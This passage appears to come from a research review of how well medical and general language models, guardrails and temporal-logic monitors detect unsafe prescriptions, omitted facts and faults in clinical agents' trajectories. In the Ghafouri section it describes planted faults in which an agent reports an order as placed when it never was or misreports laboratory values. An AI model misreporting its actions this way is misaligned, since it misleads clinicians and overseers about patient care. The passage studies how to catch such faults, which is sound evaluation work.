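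The guardrail's training data included 16,000 records on interactions, from 8,000 pairs, but only 1,452 on contraindications. The table compares the results with each model's average on the other six text-only subsets, which cover treatment errors, compliance and ethics.

| Model | Interactions | Contraindications | Other six subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingSante MedGuard 27B | 59.1 | 63.1 | 95.0 |
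| Claude Fable 5 | 57.2 | 66.7 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 62.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8 | 58.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (before training) | 49.6 | 58.6 | 83.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (medical model) | 48.9 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical model) | 45.0 | 46.6 | 70.5 |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 9.5 points on drug interactions and 4.5 points on contraindications. The resulting guardrail scored 1.9 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on interactions but 3.6 points lower on contraindications, for which it had far fewer training examples. Neither medical model scored higher than Qwen3.5 27B did before fine-tuning.

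Training on labelled verdicts alone produced only part of the gain. Without the data that taught separate checking skills, such as finding unsupported claims, the 27B model scored 50.7 on interactions. With that data it scored 60.1, and the final stage of training then lowered the score slightly. The 4B and 9B models also gained more from the skills data than from the final stage. They finished within a point of the 27B model, so a larger model had almost no advantage on interactions after training.

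### What an F1 of 59 means

A score of 59.1 is either better or worse than always answering "unsafe", depending on which F1 the team calculated. Each of these subsets contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe prescriptions, so always answering "unsafe" scores 66.7 if F1 is computed for the unsafe class alone, but 33.3 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of both classes.

| Checker | F1 for "unsafe" | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
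|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unsafe" | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Always answers "safe" | 0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The LingSante MedGuard Team calls the measure "F1" for the two prescription subsets. Elsewhere it labels identical scores on several other subsets as macro-F1, so the prescription scores are most likely macro-F1 too.

However, two general guardrails, Qwen3Guard 4B and 8B, scored exactly 50.0 on both tasks, which doesn't fit that reading. They are designed to detect subjects such as violence and self-harm, so they probably labelled almost every prescription safe. That would give an accuracy of 50.0 but a macro-F1 of about 33.3.

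The 4B model that drifted towards answering "safe" during reinforcement learning scored 14.6 on interactions. If verdicts are readable and pairs are balanced, a checker that does at least as well as guessing has a macro-F1 of at least 33.3. The 14.6 would make sense as the F1 for the unsafe class, so the team may have used different measures for different models, and small differences in these columns mean little.

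If 59.1 is a macro-F1, the guardrail's accuracy is at least 59.1%, because macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy on balanced pairs. Its paired discrimination Δ is then at least 0.18. If 5% of prescriptions contained a violation, about 7% of the warnings from a checker with 59% sensitivity and a 41% false-alarm rate would be correct. If 59.1 is instead the F1 for the unsafe class, a checker that flagged everything would score 66.7, which is higher than the guardrail's score and equal to Claude Fable 5's on contraindications. A hospital couldn't rely on these models to screen prescriptions for interactions under either reading.

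### Do the labels explain the low scores?

Simple labelling mistakes probably explain little of the difficulty. The physicians who reviewed 500 examples from the benchmark's safety section disagreed with only about seven labels. Prescriptions make up 48% of that section, so even if all seven disagreements concerned prescriptions, the error rate among those labels would be about 3%.

The labelling rule is a more likely problem. In the guardrail's training data, minor, moderate and major interactions all count as "unsafe". But doctors often prescribe interacting drugs together and monitor the patient, so a model that calls such a combination acceptable may be clinically right and still be marked wrong. The test labels also depend on whether a database lists a risk, not on how serious the risk is. A physician who knows this rule can agree with a label without thinking the prescription is dangerous.

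A mismatch over severity can't be the whole explanation, though. The guardrail was trained on 16,000 records labelled by nearly the same rule, which should have been enough for it to learn that every recorded interaction counts, but it still did poorly on new cases. A model can learn the rule without learning which of thousands of drug pairs interact, and training on some pairs may help little with others.

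Training has worked much better on the benchmark by Khosravi and colleagues, which also tests prescriptions against patient details. A trained 4B model caught over 95% of the unsafe prescriptions and flagged only about 13% of the safe ones. This benchmark lists the patient's details in separate fields, while RxSafeBench cases mention the important fact within a conversation. The Khosravi cases also come from drug reference pages, so their risks may be better known. No experiment has varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

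### MedGemma finds interactions but misjudges their severity

Blotske and colleagues separate finding a drug interaction from judging how serious it is. They tested MedGemma 27B, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B on 750 cases. The labels came from the drug reference Lexidrug, and three board-certified clinical pharmacists reviewed every case. Lexidrug grades interactions from A (none known) through C (monitor the patient) and D (consider changing the treatment) to X (avoid the combination).

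The team gave the models three tasks, each with 250 cases:

- **Two drugs:** decide whether a proposed grade for the pair is correct. Each pair appeared once with its true grade and once with a wrong one.
- **Three drugs:** decide which of two candidate drugs interacts with a third.
- **Four to six drugs:** find the interacting pair in the list.

| Accuracy | MedGemma 27B | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B | Guessing |
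|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs, judging the grade | 50.1% | 61.0% | 59.8% | 50% |
| Three drugs | 84.9% | 86.6% | 81.5% | 50% |
| Four to six drugs | 80.0% | 71.3% | 68.6% | 7% to 17% |

MedGemma was better than GPT-4o-mini and Llama at finding the interacting pair in a longer list of drugs, but it did no better than chance at judging whether a severity grade was correct. Its F1 on the grading task was 42.2%, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 59.7% for Llama, and it rejected about 62% of the correct grades. A hospital that used MedGemma to rank alerts by urgency would therefore get poor rankings, even if the model had found the right pairs.

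Blotske and colleagues conclude that performance generally falls as the number of drugs grows. The scores don't clearly show this, because guessing also becomes harder. Four drugs form six possible pairs, so a random guess is right 17% of the time. Six drugs form 15 pairs, which lowers that to about 7%. MedGemma's accuracy fell by only 5 points between the second and third tasks, while the accuracy of random guessing fell by at least 33 points. Finding an interaction among a few drugs therefore doesn't seem much harder for MedGemma than choosing between two.

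Severity had a clearer effect. In the longer lists, MedGemma found 73.8% of grade C interactions, 85.0% of grade D and 80.5% of grade X, the combinations that patients should avoid altogether. The other two models also did worst on grade C, at 65.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 58.3% for Llama. A test that counts every minor interaction as a violation will therefore look harder than one limited to serious interactions, although MedGemma still missed about one in five grade X interactions.

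The study can't show what medical training contributed, since it didn't include Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose counterpart of MedGemma. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 were also already old when the study appeared. For Llama on three drugs, the paper reports a score of 81.5% but a 95% confidence interval of 93.2% to 98.4%, which doesn't contain that score, so this result needs particular caution.

The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. Every case in the second and third tasks contains exactly one interaction, and the model has this information. A checker in a hospital would first have to decide whether there is any interaction, and for a patient on ten medicines it could misjudge any of 45 pairs.

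### A fine-tuned prescription reviewer

Prescription review covers more than drug interactions, so an overall improvement at it may come from catching simpler errors. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes RxBench, a test of prescription review by researchers at Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its questions come from textbooks for clinical pharmacists and cover 14 types of error. A reviewer can spot a few types, such as missing or unclear information, by reading one prescription, but must combine several facts to catch interactions, duplicated drugs, allergies and contraindications.

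RxBench contains 1,380 multiple-choice questions and 879 short-answer questions. The short-answer questions are the closest to the work of checking prescriptions. The model reads the patient's details and the prescription, then either names the type of error and suggests a correction or says it found no problem. The type of error counts for 40% of the score and the correction for 60%, but an answer with the wrong type scores zero.

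Yang and colleagues tested 18 models and then fine-tuned a mid-ranked one, the general-purpose Qwen3-32B, on about 2,500 short-answer cases. They used low-rank adaptation, the method also used for PrecepTron. The fine-tuned model scored nearly 30% higher than the original, in relative terms, and 17% higher than Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. It ranked first on the short-answer questions, ahead of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and second to Gemini at naming the type of error.

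This compares the model with its own base, so the gain comes from fine-tuning. But the training and test cases both came from pharmacist textbooks, and these cases are tidier than real prescriptions. The model could learn how the books describe errors and which corrections they expect, which would raise its score because answers are scored by similarity to a reference answer.

The published results also don't break down the fine-tuned model's gain by type of error. The model could have improved mainly at recognising wrong doses, at recognising interactions, or at choosing between overlapping labels such as "contraindicated drug" and "unsuitable patient population". The study therefore supports training on labelled prescription errors, but it doesn't show whether that training helps a model detect errors that depend on several drugs or facts together.

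Absolute scores on this task were low. In a 100-question comparison that included 39 short-answer questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average among the general-purpose models, at 0.43 out of 1. Three groups of pharmacists averaged between 0.25 and 0.32 in a closed-book test. The pharmacists' low scores suggest that the marking is strict and that several answers may be defensible. RxBench included Gemma 3 27B but not MedGemma, so it doesn't compare a general-purpose model with its specialised version.

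### Which errors general-purpose models miss

*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) breaks down the results of five general-purpose models by type of error. The tests took place at Beijing Youan Hospital in April 2026 and used 100 prescriptions from a national skills competition for Chinese pharmacists. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems. Each model had internet access and had to list everything wrong with each prescription. Two pharmacists gave a point only if the model identified the problem and gave the right reason.

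Kimi K2 found 70.4% of the problems, DeepSeek 64.8%, Qwen3.5-Plus 56.7%, Doubao 52.2% and ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) 45.2%. GPT-4o-mini is small and outdated, so its last place isn't evidence about OpenAI's current models. The table shows the five models' average and range.

| Type of problem | Number | Average found | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form or route | 18 | 77.8% | 66.7% to 88.9% |
| Wrong dose or usage | 94 | 64.3% | 44.7% to 78.7% |
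| Wrong solvent | 26 | 44.6% | 26.9% to 57.7% |
| Contraindication | 44 | 68.2% | 52.3% to 81.8% |
| Duplicated drug | 12 | 63.3% | 50.0% to 75.0% |
| Drug interaction | 33 | 46.7% | 30.3% to 72.7% |
| Drug doesn't fit the diagnosis | 41 | 41.5% | 17.1% to 58.5% |

The first three types usually concern a single order, and the other four require comparing the order with another drug or a fact about the patient. We can calculate from these figures that the models found 62% of the single-order problems and 54% of those that require a comparison. All five models did better on single orders, by 4 (Kimi) to 16 (DeepSeek) percentage points. The division is rough, because whether a dose is wrong can depend on the patient's age or kidney function. Two further problems each concern a missing step, an allergy test.

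The type of comparison a model must make affects detection more than whether it must make one at all. The models found contraindications slightly more often than wrong doses, perhaps because the diagnosis and the patient's details are at the top of the prescription, but they missed more than half of the drug interactions. The ranking of the models also changed with the task. Qwen was third overall but best at interactions, finding 72.7% of them, while DeepSeek was second overall and found only 39.4%. A hospital that chose a checker by its overall score could get one that often misses the errors it most needs to catch.

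Duplicated drugs are the closest this test comes to covering cumulative doses. To detect a duplicate, a model has to notice that two products contain the same or a similar drug, but it doesn't have to add up the amounts. The test has only 12 examples of this type, so the differences between models on them are unreliable. None of the other studies in this section reports separate results on cumulative doses either.

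In their main results, Huang and colleagues reported only sensitivity, the share of known problems that a model found. They recorded incorrect extra findings but didn't count them in those results, so a model that listed every conceivable problem would have done well. The calculation for ten medicines shows why sensitivity alone isn't enough for interactions.

### Katana AI on hospital patients

The most favourable result for a specialised model comes from a study of real patients. In *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients*, Sivakumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) evaluated Katana AI, a language model made for healthcare, using the medication charts of 39 surgical inpatients with a median age of 70, collected between September 2025 and February 2026. They checked the interactions found by Katana AI, pharmacists and ChatGPT against the British National Formulary,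 a standard UK drug reference.

Katana AI reported 125 interactions, of which 117 (93.6%) were correct. Pharmacists reached 85.9%, and ChatGPT did substantially worse than both. Katana AI's lead over the pharmacists was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Katana AI took 32 seconds per review on average, about the same as ChatGPT, and the pharmacists took 227 seconds.

The 93.6% is precision, not sensitivity. A model that reported only the best-known interactions could have high precision while missing many others. To compare the three properly, a hospital would also need to know how many of the interactions in the reference each found.

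Katana AI's precision is still impressive for a task that requires checking medicines against each other. The 39 patients took 293 medicines, about 7.5 each, which makes at least 950 pairs of medicines taken by the same patient. Katana AI gave eight wrong warnings, so it falsely flagged only about 1% of the harmless pairs. Those warnings could still have affected as many as eight patients, or one in five.

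The study can't show that medical training caused the difference, because Katana AI and ChatGPT may also differ in their underlying models, instructions and access to drug references. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that healthcare models may be more reliable because they learn from validated drug information. If Katana AI's sources overlap with the British National Formulary, it has an advantage on a test that uses the formulary as the answer key. That advantage would also be useful in practice, but a hospital might get much of it by giving a general-purpose model the same reference to consult.

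## Can specialised models detect violations that depend on a sequence of steps?

Few studies have tested this, and none shows that medical knowledge helps. MedGemma did worse than Gemma 3 on agents' trajectories, though it was most clearly worse on doses, which don't depend on a sequence of steps. Training on labelled reasoning steps made a general-purpose model a much better checker, but it still missed almost half of the errors where a necessary step was left out. General-purpose models also lose track of rules about the order of events, even when the events have nothing to do with medicine.

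### The faults that judges miss in an agent's trajectory

Ghafouri planted eight types of fault in agents' trajectories, so the results can show which types are hardest for language models to detect. The table shows how the six judges performed when given the full trajectory and told to check each step.

| Fault | Number | Average sensitivity | Flagged by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
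| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% |
| Order reported as done but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% |
| Laboratory or other value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% |

Average Δ was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, and between 0.45 and 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. Δ was 0.22 higher for wrong patients, doses and units than for skipped checks and orders never placed (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29), although Ghafouri had expected missing steps to be easier to detect than wrong values.

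Skipped laboratory checks are less of an exception than they look. The judges flagged 95% of them, the same share as for wrong codes, but they also flagged at least 21% of the correct originals, in which the agent had looked up the result before placing the order. Across all correct trajectories, they flagged only 6%. The 21% follows from Δ = S − F, because Δ for these faults was at most 0.74, so the false-alarm rate F within these pairs was at least 0.95 − 0.74 = 0.21.

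So the judges often flagged this kind of order whether or not the required check was present. If 5% of such orders lacked the check, at most 19% of the warnings would be correct.

On pairs with misreported values, by contrast, the judges rarely raised false alarms but missed half of the faults. To catch a misreported value, a judge has to compare a number in the agent's answer or reasoning with the record system's reply several steps earlier. When the judges saw the agent's tool calls but not the replies, they had nothing to compare the number with, and Δ was about zero. Adding the replies raised Δ by 0.64.

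Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered Δ by 0.18. The reasoning may repeat the wrong value as if it were established, making the answer look better supported than it is, but Ghafouri didn't test this explanation.

Some judges identified the contradiction but still passed the trajectory. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine with explanations stating that the reported value contradicted the record. The LingSante MedGuard Team saw a similar error in training, when a model interpreted the evidence correctly but gave the wrong verdict. The model already has the relevant fact in these cases, so more medical knowledge wouldn't obviously help. It needs to learn to treat a misreported value as a violation.

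Voting doesn't help with these faults either. A majority of the judges flagged only 35% of them, fewer than the average judge caught alone. All 18 of the more harmful faults that the majority missed were of this kind.

### Where MedGemma lost ground

MedGemma did worse than Gemma particularly on medication doses, which a judge can often check by looking at one order. This doesn't fit the natural expectation that medical training would help most with single items, such as the usual dose of a drug, and least with sequences.

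The six judges gave 108 verdicts on dose faults, and about eight of those verdicts missed the fault. Four of the misses were tenfold overdoses that only MedGemma failed to flag.

Doses can't explain the whole gap between the two models, however. MedGemma's overall sensitivity was 7 points lower than Gemma's, so it missed about 29 more faults. Only 18 of the faults concern doses, so even if Gemma had caught all of them and MedGemma none, MedGemma would still have missed about 11 more faults of other types. These figures give no evidence that MedGemma was better at following steps, but the test included only 38 skipped checks, too few to show whether medical training makes a model worse at detecting faults that depend on a sequence of steps.

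### Why missing information is hard to find

Omissions are even harder to detect in clinical notes than in agents' trajectories. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose judges on notes like those that AI scribes write from recorded consultations. Each faulty note differs from a correct version by one planted error. In 293 of them, the researchers removed a fact mentioned in the consultation, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and in another 202 they added or altered something. The judge read one note at a time, together with the transcript.

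Fox and colleagues measured how often the faulty note got a worse score than its twin, counting ties as half. For yes-or-no verdicts, this has a simple relation to Δ:

b₁₀/n + ½(b₁₁ + b₀₀)/n = (1 + Δ)/2

A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a Δ of 0. With this conversion, the eight versions of the judge had a Δ of 0.58 to 0.89 on added or altered content and 0 to 0.27 on omissions. The conversion is only approximate for judges that give marks out of ten.

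None of the eight versions was usable on single notes. The one with the highest Δ flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Two others caught about 40% of the omissions but also flagged 32% of the complete notes. Rewording the prompt, asking the judge eight times and using software to search for a better prompt did not fix this.

A wrong statement gives the judge some text to compare with the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing to point at. Fox and colleagues therefore turned the question round. They had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. They did this in two ways:

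- **A series of separate calls:** one call lists the facts without seeing the note, another grades how serious it would be to lose each fact, and further calls check which facts are present. A program flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This caught 24.6% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.
- **One long prompt:** a single call follows the same procedure, with room to reason before answering. This caught 36.9% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

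If 5% of notes lacked an important fact, about 32% of the warnings from the separate calls would be correct, compared with about 24% of those from the single prompt. Both methods missed more than 60% of omissions. When the note mentioned the removed fact again under another heading, the single prompt caught 4 of 57 omissions and the separate calls caught none.

Breaking the task into small questions seems to help the judge more than giving it extra information. On a smaller set of notes, a plain judge had a Δ of about 0.14. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised Δ to 0.27, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 0.57. Letting the plain judge reason for longer, without a list, gave a Δ of 0.34.

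These results depend partly on the model. A Gemini judge with one of the plain prompts caught about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%, which the main GPT judge couldn't do. The Gemini judge was still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. The flagging thresholds also stopped working on real notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own thresholds.

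None of the judges was a medical model. Medical training might help a model identify which facts a note must include, but it's less clear why it would help the model detect that one is missing.

By contrast, judges caught 95% of the skipped checks in Ghafouri. One possible reason is that an order for potassium prompts a judge to look for the potassium result that should come before it, while nothing in a note prompts it to look for an allergy the patient mentioned once. This would also fit the high false-alarm rate on correct orders, if the judges react partly to the order itself.

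### Checking rules about time

A rule about the order of steps is easier to test if someone writes it precisely. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It adds a few operators for time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

- □p means that p is true at every step from now on.
- ◇p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- ○p means that p is true at the next step.
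- p U q means that p stays true until q happens, and that q does happen.

Take the clinic that requires a clotting test before anyone renews a patient's warfarin. The rule for the first renewal is

(¬renew U test) ∨ □¬renew

Either nobody renews the drug until there has been a test, or nobody renews it at all. To also require a new test before every later renewal, the clinic can add □(renew → ○((¬renew U test) ∨ □¬renew)), which restarts the requirement after each renewal.

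A simple program, called a monitor, can apply the rule one step at a time. After each step it rewrites the rule to leave only what still has to hold:

| Step | Agent's action | What remains of the first rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the medication list | The same rule |
| 2 | Records the blood pressure | The same rule |
| 3 | Renews the warfarin | False, so this is a violation |

If the agent had ordered and received a clotting test at step 2, the rule would have been satisfied and the monitor could have stopped checking it. A thousand unrelated steps between the test and the renewal would make no difference, because the monitor doesn't have to store them.

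Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, compared this approach with language models that judge a whole record directly. They had AI agents deliver packages by truck, cook a meal in a text game and carry out a simulated science experiment. The agents had to follow rules such as delivering one package before another, and sometimes broke them. The researchers then tested four ways of finding the violations:

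1. A language model reads the record and the rules in ordinary English.
2. The model also gets examples of actions that follow or break each rule.
3. The model also gets a correct list of the relevant facts at every step.
4. A language model only labels the facts at each step, and a monitor applies the rules.

The combination of labels and a monitor had the highest F1. Even with the smallest models as labellers, it beat the largest models working as judges. Labelling is easier than judging because the model only has to answer questions such as whether an action picks up the knife. Qwen 2.5 7B labelled the science experiment with 98% accuracy, and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with 99%. In the truck task, both models were only 77% to 78% accurate, but the monitor still did better than the judges.

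Giving the judges the correct facts didn't reliably improve their F1, as it should have if they had failed because they misread individual actions. The remaining difficulty must be in combining the facts over time, such as remembering that one package is still waiting while dozens of other things happen. This fits the result from clinical notes, where a list of facts helped only a little until the model had to deal with each fact separately.

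The comparison favours the monitor in one respect, because Alamdari and colleagues took the correct answers from the same monitor with perfect labels. The monitor's answers could therefore be marked wrong only because of labelling mistakes. The judges were given the rules in English, so their answers could also be marked wrong because they interpreted an ambiguous rule differently. In a separate test, however, neither more precise wording nor the formula itself reliably improved the judges' accuracy, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause of their errors.

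Alamdari and colleagues also wrote artificial records to see what makes a sequence difficult. Each step mentioned an animal, a shape, a colour and a number chosen at random, so a model couldn't guess what came next. A simple rule required event A and then, at some later point, event B. A complex one allowed 16 different sequences of events. The researchers varied three things:

- **Distance:** they put between 1 and 1,000 steps between the relevant events. With the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10 and ended up close to guessing. The most capable models coped with the simple rule but got worse with the complex one.
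- **Number of rules:** they asked about 1 to 20 rules at once. Accuracy fell as the number rose, for the smaller models with simple rules and for all models with complex ones.
- **Number of facts:** they described more objects at each step, most of them irrelevant. Again, the smaller models got worse with the simple rule and the most capable ones only with the complex rule.

In Ghafouri's clinical results, agents had at most eight rounds to finish a task, so the relevant events were usually close together. A judge that did well on these short trajectories might do much worse on a patient's record, which can cover weeks, with dozens of rules in force at once.

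The models in these tests also worked without tools. A newer model that can write and run code could build a small monitor, which may be a better use of its abilities than reading a long record and giving a verdict.

None of the models was a medical model or fine-tuned for this task. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that future work could fine-tune models to reason about time. In a hospital, medical knowledge might be most useful in the labeller, which would have to recognise that an "INR" result is a clotting test. A specialised model could then help without having to follow the whole sequence.

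### Medical models on chains of reasoning

The studies that test medical models on sequences use short ones. The largest, *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected medical questions with step-by-step solutions and planted errors in a copy of each solution, such as a fabricated test result, a missing safety check or a deleted step that later ones depend on. Physicians reviewed the results. The faulty solutions average about ten steps, about three of them wrong, and the model has to label every step as correct or incorrect.

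The table shows the results for several models on the 6,500 faulty solutions in the test. A model that called every step correct would have a macro-F1 of 38.5.

| Model | Type | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Medical model | 39.9% | 24.2% | 57.9 |
| TxGemma 9B | Medical model | 45.4% | 30.2% | 57.7 |
| Meditron3 8B | Medical model | 9.7% | 3.6% | 46.8 |
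| QwQ 32B | General-purpose | 85.7% | 84.1% | 39.0 |
| Sky-T1 32B | General-purpose | 71.0% | 37.0% | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 79.0% | 25.7% | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 8B after training | Trained on labelled steps | 75.7% | 4.8% | 86.6 |

The five medical models in the test averaged 54.8, and six open general-purpose reasoning models averaged 53.8. These averages don't show whether medical training helped, because the test contains no matched pairs and most of the general-purpose models are much larger. Among models of similar size, Qwen3 8B, which had no medical training, scored 57.5, almost the same as the best medical model.

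Training on labelled steps made a much larger difference. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 6,870 other questions, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and its score rose from 57.5 to 86.6. Llama 3.1 8B reached 87.2 with the same training. A model that other researchers had trained to check steps in mathematics scored 62.7 on the medical test, higher than any of the medical models. Training in checking steps seems to carry over between subjects to some extent, although the mathematics model caught only 32% of the wrong medical steps.

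The trained Qwen3 caught some types of error much more often than others. It caught 97.5% of wrong numbers but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. It also caught only 67.2% of wrong medical facts, so sequences weren't its only weakness. Better medical knowledge might help it catch more of these factual errors.

Training on examples of missing steps improved a model's ability to detect them. Zheng and colleagues compared similar training sets of the same size, with and without a given type of error. Including missed safety checks raised the share of them that the model caught by 20.2 percentage points. For missing prerequisites, the gain was 7.4 points. In each case, the share of fully correct solutions with at least one false alarm rose by less than 2 points. A hospital that trains a checker therefore has good reason to include examples of skipped steps,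 though the checker will probably still miss many of them.

These results may overstate how well the trained model detects errors, because the same process produced the errors in the training and test data. Real mistakes may look different, and exam solutions are much tidier than patient records.

### Labelled sequences from other fields

Research on business processes gives some further evidence that labelled sequences help. In *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining*, Rebmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked models to recognise sequences that make no sense, such as approving an application before reviewing it. The models had no rulebook, so they had to rely on what they knew about how such processes usually work.

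With six worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had a macro-F1 of 0.51 on whole sequences, about the same as guessing. After fine-tuning on labelled sequences from other processes, it reached 0.79. When the model only had to judge whether one step could come after another, fine-tuning raised its score from 0.53 to 0.88. Whole sequences are harder partly because they contain many pairs of steps, and one bad pair makes the whole sequence wrong. The models are old, but the result agrees with the medical one in showing large gains from labelled examples and more trouble with some errors that involve several steps.

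Other work on procedures mostly tests whether a model follows the steps itself. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's reasoning about a patient with a reference pathway, one step at a time. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) score an agent's tool calls against rules written in temporal logic and use the score as a reward in training. The trained agent's compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points on held-out procedures, but Elkoussy and Perez didn't test whether the agent also got better at detecting violations in another agent's record.

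## Is missing medical knowledge the reason checkers fail?

Missing knowledge explains some failures but probably not most of them. In a study of real patient records, a general-purpose model flagged every patient who had a prescribing problem, but its review was fully correct for only a third of them. Most of its mistakes came from applying medical knowledge badly to the particular patient. The best recent medical models have more medical knowledge than the general-purpose models they build on, so medical fine-tuning addresses a real weakness, but perhaps not the main one.

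### Do medical models know more medicine?

In 2024, medical models usually didn't seem to outperform general-purpose ones on medical questions. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) gave medical models and their general-purpose counterparts 487 multiple-choice questions about cases from the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They chose recently published cases, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

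| Medical model | General-purpose model | NEJM cases (medical / general) | JAMA cases (medical / general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B | 74.1% / 74.6% | 66.4% / 65.0% |
| Med42 70B | Llama 2 70B | 56.5% / 43.5% | 52.9% / 45.7% |
| ClinicalCamel 70B | Llama 2 70B | 38.9% / 43.5% | 49.3% / 45.7% |
| JSL-MedMNX 7B | Mistral 7B | 46.7% / 46.4% | 53.6% / 52.1% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 37.2% / 46.4% | 27.9% / 52.1% |
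| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B | 30.0% / 64.3% | 17.9% / 57.1% |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 4.9% / 26.8% | 12.9% / 44.3% |

Only Med42 clearly beat its counterpart on both sets, and three of the four small medical models did much worse than theirs. But some of these scores are weak evidence about medical knowledge. Meditron's 4.9% is far below chance, and the model didn't produce comprehensible answers until the researchers rearranged the prompt. Fine-tuning may have damaged Meditron's ability to follow instructions more than its medical knowledge.

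Another of their tests, closer to a checker's work, measured whether a model recognises that a long patient record doesn't contain the information the model needs. OpenBioLLM 70B scored 62.9 and Llama 3 70B scored 91.7, although the two were level on the journal cases. A checker with this weakness could assume that a blood test was done when the record doesn't mention one.

*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports different results for models of the same period, with medical models beating Llama 2 models of the same size on every clinical reasoning test. One of those medical models, MedAlpaca 7B, scored 22.1% on Dorfner's JAMA cases, half of Llama 2 7B's score. The results evidently depended a good deal on the questions and how researchers asked them.

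MedGemma provides better evidence that medical training helps. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared MedGemma 27B with Gemma 3 27B on 12 sets of text questions. MedGemma scored higher on 11 and the same on the twelfth, which covers clinical knowledge. It used more computation while answering, which may explain part of its lead. Physicians who rated answers from the 4B versions found factual errors in 15.4% of MedGemma's and 18.5% of Gemma's.

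MedGemma also outperforms most other medical models in tests by other researchers. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, most medical models did worse than their general-purpose counterparts, but MedGemma 27B and Baichuan-M2 32B were exceptions. The paper attributes the weaker results partly to outdated base models and to training data that came mainly from research literature, with little from patient records. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma 27B often ranked second, while the other medical models didn't beat several general-purpose ones. The models tested differed in size and generation, and the paper cautions against concluding that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

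### Specialised products against frontier models

A much-reported result from 2026 concerns commercial products. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools that answer doctors' clinical questions. *Nature Medicine* published an updated version in June 2026, with newer models. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, a news article about the study, gives these scores:

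| System | Exam questions (MedQA) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

HealthBench scores medical answers against criteria written by physicians. The 100 real questions came from doctors at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, who had asked them when using its own version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which AI system had written them, and found no significant difference in safety.

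OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are specialised products, but neither is necessarily a fine-tuned model. Each may combine a language model with a search of medical literature, its own instructions and rules about when to refuse. UpToDate Expert AI, for instance, declined to answer 19% of the real questions. Because the designs are proprietary, the researchers couldn't establish why the tools scored lower, and the result can't be used to estimate the effect of medical fine-tuning.

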